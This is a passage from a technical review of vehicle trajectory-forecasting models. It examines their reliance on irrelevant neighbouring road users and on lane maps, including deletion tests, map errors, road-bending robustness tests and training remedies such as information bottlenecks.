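| Scene Transformer, all agents, joint | 0.493 | 0.462 |

It rose slightly for two models and fell for both versions of Scene Transformer that forecast all agents. Inferring the road from other cars may explain some of the worst individual failures, but it can't be the main reason for the models' sensitivity.

Removing non-causal agents may also change the error even if those agents provide no cue. A forecaster must choose six candidate trajectories, and a small change in the scene can change which ones it chooses. In one example, the marginal Scene Transformer included the correct right turn when all agents were present but dropped it when the non-causal ones were removed. The error then rises sharply, although the model may have assigned the turn only a slightly lower probability than before. Roelofs and colleagues point out that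 training for the closest candidate does not guarantee that the six will cover different manoeuvres, since several may show the same manoeuvre at different speeds.

The deletion test shows that these forecasts depended on agents a human driver would ignore. Concluding that those agents were spurious cues requires further evidence, which nobody has supplied for most scenes.

### Too much reaction or too little?

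Rahimi and colleagues believe the field should worry less about how forecasters handle irrelevant neighbours and more about how they handle the ones that matter. Their simulator can rerun a scene without a given pedestrian, so they know how far that pedestrian shifts the target's path. They trained six forecasters on the simulated data and compared the true shift with the shift in each model's forecast. The mismatch was at least six times, and usually more than ten times, as large for pedestrians who affected the target as for those who did not. They conclude that current models already cope fairly well with the removal of a single irrelevant agent.

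That conclusion needs care, because a model that ignored everybody would also pass the test perfectly. The models' treatment of the pedestrians who did matter is a better guide. AutoBots, a transformer and one of the more accurate models in the comparison, generally underestimated their effect, most severely when they influenced the target only through somebody else. The equivalent in traffic would be a forecaster that reacts to the car directly ahead but too little to whatever made that car brake.

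More recent results from real traffic also suggest that models are better at ignoring irrelevant agents than the 2022 figures implied. Jost and colleagues repeated the deletion test on two newer transformers, using the same labels:

| Model | Change in error, causal agents deleted | Change in error, non-causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% |

In the 2022 study, deleting the causal agents changed the error at most 1.2 times as much as deleting all the others. For MTR and EDA, it changed the error four to five times as much, even though non-causal agents usually outnumber causal ones several times over. The two studies used different training data and may have evaluated the models differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

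Distance could produce much of this pattern. Causal agents are usually closer to the target, and in MTR's encoder each token attends only to the tokens nearest to it. A model that weighted neighbours purely by distance would also react more to causal agents.

### Five training runs, little agreement

If a forecaster has learned how road users influence each other, training it again from a different random start should teach it much the same thing. Jost and colleagues tested this on nuScenes by training Q-EANet five times. For each neighbour in each scene, they used Shapley values to count how many of the five networks it helped by lowering their negative log-likelihood (NLL).

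The five networks agreed about as often as expected by chance. If each verdict were a coin toss, all five would match for one neighbour in sixteen. Randomness in the forecasts themselves does not explain the disagreement, because a single trained network gave mostly the same verdicts when Jost and colleagues ran it with five different random seeds.

The disagreement among the five networks is stronger evidence of a problem than the deletion tests. A cyclist can count as harmful in one scene merely because the recorded driver behaved unusually. But the recorded driver is the same for all five networks, so if they had all learned to treat cyclists the same way, they would all be wrong together. The driver's unusual behaviour therefore can't explain why they disagree.

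The benchmark score does not reflect these differences. Across the five runs, the average error varied by only about a centimetre around 1.053 metres. An engineer who retrained the model might see an identical score and assume that nothing had changed, even though the new network reacted differently to the cyclist.

Two milder explanations may account for some of the disagreement. First, several neighbours may carry the same information. If five parked cars line the kerb, one network may rely on the first and another on the third, and both find the edge of the road. Second, the count ignores the size of each effect, so a neighbour that barely changes the error counts as much as one that determines the forecast. If most neighbours in a scene have little effect, the results for most of them will be close to random even in a good model. Counting only the neighbours with large effects would show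 whether the networks agree on the ones that matter.

Jost and colleagues trained MTR five times on Waymo data and checked how often the agents that humans had labelled as causal improved its forecasts. These agents helped only slightly more often than chance, and many of them raised the error. The non-causal agents matched the chance pattern. Jost and colleagues conclude that MTR does not prioritise the agents that matter.

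But a model that almost ignored non-causal agents would produce that pattern too, since tiny effects are as likely to help the forecast as to hurt it. MTR also reacts about five times as strongly to deleting causal agents as to deleting non-causal ones, which contradicts the conclusion. Its reactions often fail to improve the forecast, however.

Non-causal agents that were harmful in all five networks raised the NLL by more than 4 on average, a large increase that suggests not all of the effects are tiny. However, chance would put only about 3% of agents in that group, and a few extreme scenes could dominate the average because the NLL has no upper limit.

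### Does the harm cancel the help?

Jost and colleagues report that the positive and negative contributions of neighbours nearly cancel out. To check this, they compared each model's error with all neighbours, with only its Super Agents (the neighbours that lowered the NLL in that scene), and with none. The last column below is calculated from their figures. For Q-EANet, the Super Agents alone reduce the error by 0.155 metres compared with having no neighbours. Adding the remaining neighbours raises it by 0.092 metres, which cancels 59% of that reduction.

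| Model and data | All neighbours | Super Agents only | No neighbours | Share of the help cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-EANet, nuScenes | 1.053 m | 0.961 m | 1.116 m | 59% |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 0.948 m | 0.882 m | 1.024 m | 46% |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 m | 0.695 m | 0.893 m | 3% |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 m | 0.667 m | 0.841 m | 3% |
| BeTop, Waymo pairs | 0.988 m | 0.912 m | 1.221 m | 25% |

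The claim holds far better on nuScenes than on Waymo. Without neighbours, MTR's average error rises by 28% and its share of missed targets rises from 16.4% to 24.8%. Restricting MTR to its Super Agents improves its accuracy by half a centimetre, much less than the difference between training runs. Judging by these figures, MTR already gets nearly all the benefit it can from its neighbours.

The amount of training data may explain much of the contrast. Jost and colleagues trained MTR and EDA on 20% of the Waymo data, which is about twenty times as much driving as nuScenes contains. A network trained on the smaller nuScenes dataset can more easily memorise accidental details of the traffic around each target. Waymo also selected its scenes for interactions, so models can learn more from neighbours there. The comparison can't separate these causes, because the models and the scoring differ too.

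BeTop is the exception among the Waymo models. It forecasts two interacting agents jointly, so Jost and colleagues kept both and removed everyone else. Harm from some neighbours cancelled a quarter of the help from the others, even though BeTop had trained on the full dataset. The joint task or the more interactive scenes may be responsible. The number of neighbours may also matter, since the analysis of MTR and EDA left out scenes with more than 24 agents. Irrelevant neighbours are most numerous in crowded scenes, so the 3% may understate their harm to MTR in a busy city centre.

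Training on a fifth of the data probably biases the result the other way. Roelofs and colleagues trained MultiPath++ on different amounts of Waymo data, then measured how much its error changed when they deleted the non-causal agents. The change was 37% for the network trained on a fifth of the data and 25% for the one trained on all of it. A fully trained MTR might therefore be even less sensitive to irrelevant neighbours than the version in the table.

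The LAformer figures are the least reliable. Jost and colleagues retrained the model, and their version came close to the published test score for the best of ten candidates (0.948 metres against 0.93) but was much worse for the best of five (1.604 metres against 1.19). They infer that LAformer is poor at judging which of its candidates are likely. But the gap between the two scores was much smaller in the published model, so the fault may lie in the retrained version. Their Q-EANet came within a few centimetres of its published scores on both measures.

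For LAformer, the share of the help that is cancelled varies widely with the measure, from 12% for the best of five candidates to 46% for the best of ten and 75% for the NLL. Removing all neighbours raised LAformer's best-of-five error by 19%, twice the increase for Q-EANet, although Jost and colleagues suggest that LAformer uses neighbours less than Q-EANet does because its design concentrates on selecting lanes.

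### Choosing neighbours with hindsight

A more serious problem affects the Super Agent column for every model in the table. As in the insertion test, Jost and colleagues chose the Super Agents by their effect on the known outcome. Choosing them this way would reduce the error even if neighbours carried no information.

Suppose a scene has ten neighbours and each one randomly raises or lowers the error by two centimetres. With all ten present, these shifts cancel on average. If somebody then looks at the outcome and keeps only the neighbours that lowered the error, about five remain and the error falls by about ten centimetres. Keeping only the Super Agents lowered Q-EANet's error by nine centimetres. Modest random effects could therefore produce the whole gain, and in that case no filter that works without knowing the future could recover any of it.

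The disagreement between training runs gives this worry some support. If five versions of Q-EANet agree on the helpful neighbours only as often as chance, one version's Super Agents are close to a random selection for another. A simple control would be to test them on a second network. If the error still fell, those neighbours would carry information that any good model could use; otherwise, most of the gain would come from hindsight. Another control would be to use the random agents from Makansi and colleagues' test and count how many qualify as Super Agents.

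Using hindsight to choose which neighbours to drop can only make the gain look larger, so the small gain on Waymo is easier to interpret than the large one on nuScenes. Even with hindsight, Jost and colleagues could improve MTR by only half a centimetre, which suggests that its neighbours do little harm to its forecasts. However, scenes containing only Super Agents are emptier than those MTR trained on. If MTR handles such scenes badly, the loss in accuracy could hide part of a larger gain.

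## When the lane map is missing, wrong or unfamiliar

Researchers can test a forecaster's use of the lane map much as they test its use of neighbours, by removing the map or changing it. A forecaster that relies on lanes can run into difficulty in four situations, and each calls for a different response:

| Situation | Example at the junction | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| No map | The self-driving car has left the mapped area | Forecast from the tracks alone, with wider spreads |
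| Map with errors | The map leaves out the right turn, or draws it two metres too far along | Give uncertain lanes less weight |
| Correct map of an unusual road | The main road bends sharply just ahead of the target | Follow the bend, even though the target is still driving straight |
| Correct map that the driver disobeys | The target moves into the oncoming lane to pass a parked van | Keep a candidate that leaves the lane |

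### Training without a map

Most experiments on missing maps retrain the model without a map, so they measure how much accuracy is lost by designing a system without maps. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the average error for vehicles rose by 23%, even though the network still received data on neighbouring road users. These experiments don't measure what happens when a model trained with a map loses it on the road.

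Some forecasters can't run at all without a lane map. Sun, Lingrand and Precioso point out in *Exploring the Road Graph in Trajectory Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2023) that PGP and LAformer are among them. PGP would have no nodes from which to sample a route, and LAformer would have no segments over which to spread its lane probabilities. The paper also cites a drop of about 10% on most common measures for mmTransformer, a 2021 model that doesn't use a lane graph. A model like MTR could in principle run with all its map tokens marked as invalid, but such scenes would be unlike anything in its training data.

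Supporters of map-free forecasting argue that good maps are often unavailable. Xiang, Zhang and Nan (2023), in *A Fast and Map-Free Model for Trajectory Prediction in Traffics*, add that maps are expensive and slow to build. Their network first encodes each vehicle's motion and then the interactions between vehicles. They report that on Argoverse it beat earlier map-free models and most of the leading map-based ones, and ran faster.

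*Intra-Agent Motion* is more cautious about the comparison. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) presents a newer map-free model and concedes that a gap to the best map-based ones remains. The table sets its results on the Argoverse validation data beside those that *SHARP* lists for map-based models. All are for the best of six candidates over three seconds:

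| Model | Map | Average error, metres | Endpoint error, metres | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIMP (2020), map module removed | No | 0.86 | 1.39 | 16% |
| New map-free model (2025) | No | 0.72 | 1.13 | 12% |
| mmTransformer (2021) | Yes | 0.71 | 1.15 | 11% |
| HPNet (2024) | Yes | 0.64 | 0.87 | 7% |
| SHARP (2026) | Yes | 0.58 | 0.90 | 7% |

The 2025 map-free model performs about as well as a 2021 map-based model, but its endpoint error is 26–30% higher than those of SHARP and HPNet. The networks differ in other ways, so the map may not account for the whole gap. However, a three-second test may understate the map's value. At its present speed, the target in the junction example would only just reach the turning in that time, and the choice of road matters much more after eight seconds.

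According to the paper, the gap exists because lane connections directly restrict where a vehicle can go. A map-free model has to infer these restrictions from a short stretch of past motion and from the other agents.

"Map-free" can also mean that the model gets the road layout from its sensors. *BEVTraj* (2025) replaces the hand-made map with *bird's-eye-view features*, a grid of numbers that a network computes from sensor data to represent the scene from above. It still treats road structure as necessary, but aims to get it from spatial cues in the sensor data. *SIPTraj* (2026) argues that such models copy the design of map-based models too closely, because sensor features don't supply the same structural information in the same form.

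### Longer lane segments

A less drastic experiment keeps the map but divides it more coarsely. Sun, Lingrand and Precioso cut the lanes of nuScenes into segments of different lengths and tested PGP and LAformer with each:

| Segment length | PGP, average error | PGP, missed | LAformer, average error | LAformer, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 1.26 m | 52% | 1.20 m | 36% |
| 10 metres | 1.25 m | 52% | 1.19 m | 37% |
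| 15 metres | 1.26 m | 51% | 1.20 m | 37% |
| 20 metres | 1.27 m | 51% | 1.26 m | 41% |

Segment length hardly affected PGP's performance. LAformer's performance was stable with segments of up to 15 metres and then got worse, probably because it has to identify the target's segment at every future step. A car travelling at 10 metres per second spends two seconds on a 20-metre segment, so four successive nuScenes steps can have the same label. PGP uses its segments mainly to choose a route, and a route through a junction is the same whether it is divided into four nodes or sixteen.

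They also suspected that fast cars might need longer segments than slow ones. A version of PGP with segments of 5 to 15 metres, depending on speed, did no better than the others, with an average error of 1.28 metres.

These results provide little evidence about how the models handle missing map information. Each segment is a sequence of points, so a long one can still describe the shape of the lane. The experiment shows that the models tolerate having the same map divided differently.

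### Maps drawn while driving

A car can also draw its own map as it drives, using a network such as VectorMapNet. This keeps the map up to date, but its polylines contain errors. A lane divider may be in the wrong place, mislabelled as a road boundary, or missing because a lorry hid it.

A standard forecaster cannot distinguish a lane that the cameras saw clearly from one that the mapping network guessed. If the map places the right turn two metres too far along, the forecast may shift with it. If the map leaves out the turn, PGP has no route into the side road. If the turn reappears at the next update, the right-turn candidate returns, and the planner must handle a changed forecast even though the driver has done nothing new.

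Shan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Under Scrutiny*, measured this flicker in 42 mapping models and variants on nuScenes. They took pairs of nearby moments, matched each predicted line to the same real one, and moved both predictions into the same coordinates. They then compared whether the line was present, where it lay and how much it curved, and combined the results into a stability score out of 100. Accuracy is also out of 100:

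| Mapping model | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 44.1 | 71.6 |
| MapTR with information from earlier moments | 51.3 | 66.6 |
| MapTRv2 | 61.4 | 73.9 |
| BeMapNet | 61.4 | 81.9 |
| StreamMapNet | 63.3 | 91.9 |
| MapTracker | 76.0 | 90.4 |

MapTRv2 and BeMapNet are equally accurate but differ by eight points in stability. Giving MapTR information from earlier moments made it more accurate but less stable. Still, accuracy and stability have a correlation of about 0.6 across the twelve entries in Shan and colleagues' main comparison, so their conclusion that the two are largely independent is too strong for that comparison.

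The stability score also gives a line the full presence score if the mapping model detects it at both moments or at neither, so a model that never detects the side road gets the full presence score there. For a forecaster, a turn that is always missing from the map may be worse than one that is missing only some of the time.

Shan and colleagues illustrate the danger of flicker with two scenes. In one, a lane divider vanishes while the self-driving car is overtaking, and the car steers towards the kerb. In the other, flickering dividers make another vehicle's lane change look like a collision course. The scenes show how flicker could affect driving, but not how often it does.

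### Passing on the map's uncertainty

One remedy is to give the forecaster a measure of the mapping network's certainty about each line. Gu and colleagues (2024) used the probability that the network assigned to each line's category. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues argue that a single network can be confident but wrong, so they estimate uncertainty from disagreement between networks instead.

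Their mapping network has two output stages. The main one uses features from the last layers of the image network, and the auxiliary one uses features from an earlier layer. Both predict the position and category of every line. The difference between the two positions gives the positional uncertainty. For the category, the forecaster receives the average of the two probabilities, c and c′, together with their squared difference:

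Δc = (c − c′)²

Suppose one stage gives a line a probability of 0.9 of being a lane divider and the other gives 0.7. The average is 0.8 and the squared difference is 0.04. If both stages give 0.8, the average is the same but the difference is zero, so the forecaster can learn to rely on this line more.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on nuScenes with four mapping methods and two forecasters. In the combination they highlight, MapTRv2-Centerline with the forecaster HiVT, the average error fell by 8%, the endpoint error by 10% and the share of missed targets by 22%. Map errors therefore seem to reduce this forecaster's accuracy considerably, though the extra output stage may also have improved the map itself.

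Disagreement between the two stages is an imperfect sign of error. Both stages learn from the same data and use the same cameras, so when a lorry hides the side road, both may omit it and show no disagreement. Their outputs may also differ on a line that is correct, because the earlier features are less refined. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that the two stages are independent samples from the same distribution, which is hard to reconcile with their different inputs.

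### Bending the road

An accurate map can still show a road unlike those in the training data. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested this by reshaping the roads in recorded Argoverse scenes. They set the target's position as the origin, with the x-axis pointing forwards, and moved every map point sideways:

new position = (x, y + f(x − b))

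The function f is zero for negative inputs, and b is 5 metres, so the road stays the same until five metres ahead of the target. Three shapes for f produce a single bend, two opposite bends or a rippling road. The same change applies to the other agents, which keeps them in their lanes.

In one example, the single bend follows 0.002x³ for ten metres and then continues straight. After those ten metres, the road has moved two metres sideways and turned about 31 degrees. Forty metres ahead of the target, the lane is 17 metres to the side of its original position.

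A car can't take every bend at its recorded speed. The highest speed at which the tyres still grip is

v_max = √(μgR)

where R is the tightest radius of the bend, g is gravity and μ, the friction coefficient, is 0.7. The example bend has a radius of about 12.7 metres at its tightest, which gives a limit of 9.3 metres per second. The approaching car in the junction example drives at 10 metres per second, so Bahari and colleagues' method would slow its past track slightly.

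For each scene and each forecaster, they tried up to 60 versions of the road and kept the one that produced the most off-road positions. They tested three neural forecasters and a rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane:

| Model | Off-road forecasts, original scenes | Off-road forecasts, worst reshaped version | Off-road positions, worst reshaped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% | 23% |
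| WIMP | 1% | 63% | 22% |
| DATF | 2% | 82% | 43% |
| Lane-following rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A forecast counts as off-road if any of its positions leaves the drivable area. There were few failures in the original scenes, and most came from errors in the dataset's map of the drivable area.

The 66% is the share of scenes for which the search found at least one version that made LaneGCN fail. It doesn't mean that LaneGCN would fail on 66% of winding roads. When Bahari and colleagues limited the search to the gentlest bends, the figure was 8%, and it rose steadily as they allowed sharper ones. The failures were not all specific to one network, since 63% of the scenes that made WIMP fail also made LaneGCN fail.

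The speed rule makes the scenes physically possible but not typical. A driver five metres from a sharp bend would normally be braking already, and few people corner at the limit of their tyres' grip. The slowed track still shows a car driving as if the road were straight, so it lacks a clue about the bend that a real track would probably contain.

To check whether such roads exist, Bahari and colleagues took 20,000 random map squares, each 200 metres across, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. They used LaneGCN's map encoder to find the real roads most similar to the reshaped ones, then ran the forecaster on them. They show failures in all four places, so the problem isn't confined to invented roads. They also show some successes and give no failure rate, so the examples don't establish that the problem is common.

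### Why the forecasts left the road

Bahari and colleagues suspect that the failures come from depending too little on the map. They found that in most of the training data, the past track already reveals much of the future, so a network can do well without making much use of the map. In the reshaped scenes, the past track contains almost no information about the bend. In one of their examples, LaneGCN extends the past motion straight off the road, although its input includes the correct lanes.

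*Stay on Track* (2023) describes the same weakness. Extending a vehicle's past motion works on a straight road and in the middle of a corner, but fails before a turn, when the vehicle hasn't started to steer.

Further training partly supports this explanation. Bahari and colleagues trained LaneGCN for ten more rounds on a mixture of original and reshaped scenes. Its share of off-road forecasts in the worst reshaped scenes fell from 66% to 46%, while its accuracy on the original scenes stayed the same. The network could therefore make better use of the lanes than its original training had required. However, it still failed in nearly half of those reshaped scenes, even after training on the same kinds of bend.

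LaneGCN dates from 2020, but later transformers have the same problem. Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, ran the test on Wayformer and AutoBots. They averaged over bends of different types and strengths instead of searching for the worst one. Their score adds up how far each predicted position lies outside the road, including a safety margin, and averages the total over all six candidates:

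| Model and data | Off-road score, original scenes | Off-road score, reshaped scenes |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBots, nuScenes | 1.93 | 4.69 |
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 2.73 | 8.89 |
| AutoBots, Argoverse 2 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Wayformer, Argoverse 2 | 0.68 | 4.16 |

The score rose two- to sixfold. One candidate trajectory far from the road can raise it as much as several that just cross the edge, so it isn't a failure rate. It also includes candidates that winner-takes-all training rarely corrects. Wayformer had the lower average error on both datasets, but its predictions strayed further from the road, so the usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the weakness.

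In *Path Diffuser*, Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) test a model that generates traffic for simulations, also using altered Argoverse 2 maps. The model receives no past tracks and starts from candidate paths that follow the lanes. They report that it kept to the road 1.62 times as well as earlier methods. This fits the idea that past tracks can reduce a model's use of the road layout, but the lane-following candidates may explain the result just as well.

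### Other cities and other datasets

*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes altering test scenes, as Bahari and colleagues did, from testing on selected real ones, such as scenes from a particular region. Real scenes avoid the question of whether an altered road is realistic, but the traffic, the speeds and the way the map was made all change along with the road.

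Demmler and colleagues provide such a test. They trained QCNet on Argoverse 2, which covers American cities, or on their own recordings from Stuttgart in Germany and Sunnyvale in California. A third version trained on Argoverse 2 first and then on their recordings. The figures are the endpoint error for the best of six candidates and the share of missed targets:

| Training data | Tested on Stuttgart and Sunnyvale | Tested on Argoverse 2 |
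|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart and Sunnyvale | 0.69 m, 7% | 0.99 m, 13% |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.37 m, 20% | 0.60 m, 7% |
| Argoverse 2, then Stuttgart and Sunnyvale | 0.70 m, 7% | 0.82 m, 11% |

On the researchers' own recordings, the model trained on Argoverse 2 had roughly twice the endpoint error of a model trained on those recordings. In one roundabout scene, the Argoverse 2 model had difficulty keeping its forecasts on the road, while the other model predicted the path accurately. Argoverse 2 contains few roundabouts, so this is a real example of a correct map showing an unfamiliar road.

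Unfamiliar roads are only part of the difference between the datasets, which also differ in typical speeds and in how their maps divide lanes into segments. A comparison within Demmler and colleagues' own data removes the difference in map format:

| Training data | Endpoint error in Stuttgart | Endpoint error in Sunnyvale |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart only | 0.71 m | 0.71 m |
| Sunnyvale only | 1.78 m | 0.71 m |
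| Both | 0.71 m | 0.58 m |

The Stuttgart model did as well in Sunnyvale as the model trained there, so the move from Germany to California did little harm in itself. The Sunnyvale model did badly in Stuttgart. Demmler and colleagues attribute this to the size and variety of the training data, since they had fewer recordings from Sunnyvale and more of those came from motorways. Both places drive on the right, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would perform in left-hand traffic.

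Sun, Lingrand and Precioso propose giving each lane in a city its own learned description, so that a forecaster could retain local patterns, such as slow driving on a particular street. This might help on familiar roads, but it would not help in a new city until the model had data from there.

### Drivers who leave the mapped lanes

*SHARP* shows three Argoverse 2 scenes in which its forecasts failed. In one, a vehicle turns into a driveway that isn't on the map. In another, a vehicle waiting at a junction later turns right, though nothing in its track had suggested it would. In the third, a vehicle stops for a reason that isn't in the recorded data. The paper lists missing driveways as an example of inadequate map data but doesn't count the failures they cause.

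A car turning into an unmapped driveway looks the same in the forecaster's input as a car departing from a correct map, because each heads where the map shows no lane for it. The forecaster should initially respond to both in the same way, by giving more weight to the car's track once it slows down and starts to turn. A complete map would solve the driveway problem but wouldn't help with a driver who swings into the oncoming lane around a parked van.

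The evidence on drivers who don't follow the lanes consists mostly of single scenes like these. The off-road measures can't make up for this, because they count every forecast that leaves the drivable area as a mistake. If a driver mounts the kerb to let an ambulance pass, a forecast that correctly predicts this gets a worse off-road score than one that keeps the car in its lane. Testing forecasts of such driving would require recordings of drivers leaving their lanes, scored separately from ordinary driving.

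### Necessary guide or fragile crutch?

The argument that forecasters need lane information rests on two points. Models with maps are more accurate than models without them, and when a bend lies ahead but the driver hasn't begun to steer, the map may be the only input that shows where the car will go. Even the map-free models that use sensors are designed to recover this information from sensor data.

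Critics of relying on lane maps can point to the maps' cost, the errors in maps that cars build while driving, and forecasters that stop working without a map. Bahari and colleagues' test supports these critics less than its high failure rates suggest. The maps in that test were correct, and the forecasts failed because the networks used them too little.

A forecaster has to use the map when the past track is uninformative and disregard the map when the driver's movements contradict it. Tying forecasts more tightly to the lanes would not be enough. The lane-following rule's forecasts never left the road in the reshaped scenes, but a similar baseline on nuScenes did worse than assuming constant velocity, because real drivers change lanes.

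Testing how a forecaster uses the map requires two experiments on the same trained network. The first bends the road and keeps the map correct, and the second keeps the road unchanged and adds errors to the map. A model that only extends past tracks would do badly on the bent road and well with the faulty map, while a model that always follows the centreline would do the reverse. Bahari and colleagues ran only the first experiment, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied only the errors that mapping networks happen to make.

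## Training forecasters to use context selectively

At the junction, a selective forecaster would react to the cyclist and the braking vehicle but not to the van parked behind the target. Ordinary training does little to teach this distinction, because recordings don't show which road users influenced each other. Researchers have tried several remedies, which they often test by deleting the non-causal agents and checking whether the error changes less than before. A model that ignored every neighbour would also pass this test, so forecast accuracy and response to causal agents matter just as much.

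### Hiding neighbours during training

The simplest remedy for over-reliance on neighbouring road users is to delete some of them from the training scenes and keep the recorded path as the right answer. The model then learns to predict the same path with or without, for example, a parked van. This targets reliance only in the sense of whether the output changes when a neighbour is removed.

Roelofs and colleagues tried this with MultiPath++ in 2022. They deleted neighbours at random with a probability of 0.1, which worked better than 0.5 or 0.8. In one version any neighbour could disappear, and in the other only those that stood still. They then deleted all non-causal agents from the validation scenes and measured Abs(Δ), the average size of the change in error:

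| Neighbours deleted in training | Average error, metres | Abs(Δ), metres | Abs(Δ) as a share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| Any | 0.948 | 0.209 | 22.0% |
| Stationary only | 0.819 | 0.183 | 22.3% |

Both versions reduced the relative change by about three percentage points, but only the second, which deletes only stationary agents, improved accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that this is because stationary agents are less likely to be causal. If training deletes a vehicle braking ahead of the target but keeps the target's recorded path, the model learns that drivers sometimes slow down for no reason. Deleting a parked van avoids this problem, but deleting a stationary car at the back of a queue does not.

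They also used the human labels directly, by adding about 30,000 labelled validation scenes to the training data and deleting only non-causal agents from them. They tested on the remaining scenes. Compared with a model trained on the same scenes without deletions, the average error fell from 0.395 to 0.373 metres and Abs(Δ) from 0.150 to 0.138 metres. Because both fell, the relative change fell only from 38% to 37%. The labels were therefore not clearly better than the crude rule about stationary agents, though they covered only a small part of the training data. Jost and colleagues object that the labels are subjective and that labelling a large dataset this way would take too much work.

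Deleting neighbours in training also exposes the model to emptier roads, so it may have improved because it predicts better in sparse scenes, not because it has stopped using parked vans as cues. Results with causal agents deleted would have helped to show whether the retrained models were more selective, but Roelofs and colleagues report only the non-causal deletions for those models.

### Putting a price on information

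Jost and colleagues limit how much information about neighbours reaches the forecast, without changing the training scenes. Their method uses *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Let X be the input, Y the target's future and T a compressed version of X. An *information bottleneck* minimises

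L_IB = −I(Y; T) + β I(X; T)

The first term rewards T for information about the future. The second penalizes all the information T retains about the input, with a weight of β.

Some of what the neighbours reveal is already clear from the target's own track. The *conditional* information bottleneck therefore counts only what they add to it. If X₁ is the information about neighbours, T₁ its compressed version and X₂ the target's own past, the objective becomes

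L_CIB = −I(Y; T₁ | X₂) + β I(X₁; T₁ | X₂)

Suppose the target is about to turn right, promptly or late with equal probability, and its own track doesn't show which. The turn is late whenever a cyclist is alongside, which is half the time. A van is parked in one of eight equally likely places and has no effect on the turn. With β = 0.1, the options are:

| What T₁ retains | Bits about the future | Bits retained | Loss |
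|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether a cyclist is there | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| The cyclist and the van's place | 1 | 4 | −0.6 |

The loss is lowest when T₁ keeps the cyclist and drops the van. With β = 2, keeping the cyclist would give a loss of +1, so the loss would be lowest if T₁ dropped the cyclist too. Jost and colleagues searched for a suitable β between 0.01 and 100. They placed the bottleneck after the neighbours' encoder, before the layers that combine neighbours with the target and the lanes.

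This training improved the accuracy of the two marginal Waymo models, MTR and EDA. Over the whole validation set, MTR's average error fell from 0.673 to 0.664 metres and EDA's from 0.654 to 0.640. Both drops are larger than the usual variation between training runs. Q-EANet's error on nuScenes fell by about a centimetre, which is within that variation. It fell almost as much when the model received no neighbours, so better use of neighbours can't explain the gain. The other two models became less accurate. LAformer's best-of-ten error rose from 0.948 to 0.985 metres, and BeTop's joint error from 0.988 to 1.018.

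The deletion test shows how the bottleneck changed the models' reactions to neighbours. The last column divides the first percentage by the second:

| Model | Change in error, causal agents deleted | Change in error, non-causal agents deleted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% | 4.9 |
| MTR with bottleneck | 58.1% | 11.6% | 5.0 |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% | 4.3 |
| EDA with bottleneck | 65.6% | 14.8% | 4.4 |

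Both models reacted less to the removal of non-causal agents, but also less to the removal of causal ones, so the ratio barely changed. The bottleneck mostly reduced the influence of all neighbours. MTR's drop from 12.7% to 11.6% is smaller than the variation between runs of the original model, while EDA's drop is clearer.

When Jost and colleagues added random noise to the input tracks, LAformer's error changed by 2.1% without the bottleneck and by only 0.7% with it. The model also relied less on its neighbours with the bottleneck, since removing them all raised the error by five centimetres instead of eight. This lower reliance may have made LAformer less sensitive to noise in its neighbours' tracks.

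Jost and colleagues also trained five MTR networks with the bottleneck. The networks still disagreed about which neighbours were helpful, and causal agents improved the forecasts no more often than before. Where a causal agent helped all five networks, it helped more, lowering the negative log-likelihood by about 3 on average instead of 0.5. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the bottleneck did not make the models better at telling causal agents from non-causal ones.

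The objective itself suggests why. It rewards any information that helps predict the target's future, whether or not the neighbour influenced the target.

### Learning which agents are linked

*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) presents CRiTIC, a version of MTR with an additional network that estimates which agents influence which. The network assigns each ordered pair of agents a link strength between 0 and 1, so the link from a cyclist to the target can be strong even if the link from the target to the cyclist is weak.

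Two extra losses train the links. One encourages the network to keep only a small share of them. The other trains a small network to reconstruct masked parts of the agents' encoded tracks from the linked agents.

The links then control attention. If w_j is the attention weight on agent j, a_j the strength of its link and v_j its value vector, the output of an attention layer during training is

Σ_j w_j [a_j v_j + α(1 − a_j) n_j]

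The term n_j is random noise, and α sets its strength. Suppose the cyclist has a weight of 0.6 and a link of 1, while the van has a weight of 0.4 and a link of 0.1. The cyclist's value enters with its full weight of 0.6, but the van's enters with only 0.04, and noise takes up the other 0.36. Attending to the van now makes the forecast worse, so training moves attention towards the linked agents.

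After training, CRiTIC's α is zero and a threshold removes the weak links. The remaining weights don't have to add up to one, so the layer can exclude a vehicle even if it is the only neighbour. CRiTIC therefore changes reliance as measured both by attention weights and by the effect of deleting an agent.

Engineers can adjust the threshold without retraining. Ahmadi and colleagues tested two settings, with the Waymo car as the target:

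| Model | Share of links kept | Average error, metres | Change in error, non-causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | No link filter | 0.339 | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC | 20% | 0.362 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC | 4% | 0.389 | 9.9% |

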